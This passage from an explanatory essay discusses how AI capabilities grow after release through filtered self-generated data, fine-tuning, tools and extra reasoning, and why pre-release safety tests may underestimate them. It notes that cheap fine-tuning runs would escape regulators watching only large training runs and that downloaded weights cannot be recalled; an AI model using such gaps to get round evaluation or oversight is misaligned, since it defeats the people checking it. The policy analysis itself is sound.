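Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small model trained on a larger model's solutions to coding puzzles. Its score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when the training data included unchecked solutions, and to 38.2% when a program had first removed the wrong ones, so checking more than doubled the improvement. For tasks without such a program, AI can still generate plenty of examples, but many may be wrong.

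In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, Wen (2026) concludes that some systems have improved how they produce later improvements, but only in limited settings. Researchers have not shown that this process reliably speeds up, and Wen names feedback quality as one of the main constraints.

Automating AI research as a whole is a bigger job than producing training data. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that AI cannot yet automate this research, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. This is evidence against the fastest forecasts, which rely on AI doing research by itself. It is much less relevant to the incremental argument, which relies only on routine work on targeted data, mostly applying known methods to new tasks.

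### Evaluating models that keep improving after release

If a little training can make a rare success reliable, a safety test before release may underestimate what people will later do with a model. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 5% of attempts. Evaluators who try the task ten times have a 60% chance of seeing no success. Someone who later fine-tunes the model for that task could make it succeed far more often.

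Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models with the best available techniques, treating the results as a minimum, and adding a safety buffer by introducing protections before a model reaches a concerning level. In 2023, for example, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded on 10% of attempts. Such a low threshold makes sense because, at that rate, a user who can recognise a success and try again has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts.

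The low cost of fine-tuning also weakens rules that apply only to large training runs. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, which few organisations could afford. A fine-tuning run at 0.01% of that cost would take $5,000, and a regulator looking for huge training runs would miss it.

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) extends this concern to other improvements that don't require a better base model. Users can give a model more time to reason, connect it to tools and other software, or combine it with restricted information, such as unpublished data on pathogens. Developers can't try every combination before release, so the paper suggests they ask what a person with particular resources could get a model to do within a given time, instead of trying to find the model's absolute limit. It also recommends forecasting the overhang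 and repeating safety tests as people discover new techniques.

These forecasts are not yet accurate enough for safety decisions to rely on them heavily. The effect of extra reasoning is the easiest to predict because it often follows regular trends. Improvements from new software around a model are harder to predict because a single clever design can make a large difference.

One objection is that regulators should keep their attention on the base model, because it still limits what any of these techniques can achieve. Goemans and colleagues agree that testing base models remains important, but they reply that as weaker models become more capable, more people can reach a dangerous level of ability, even if a few companies still control the most capable systems. They therefore favour additional measures, such as making the companies that build powerful products on top of a model responsible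 for testing those products.

When a danger is discovered after a model's release, the developer can restrict a feature or block a user if people use the model through the company's own service. It can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.
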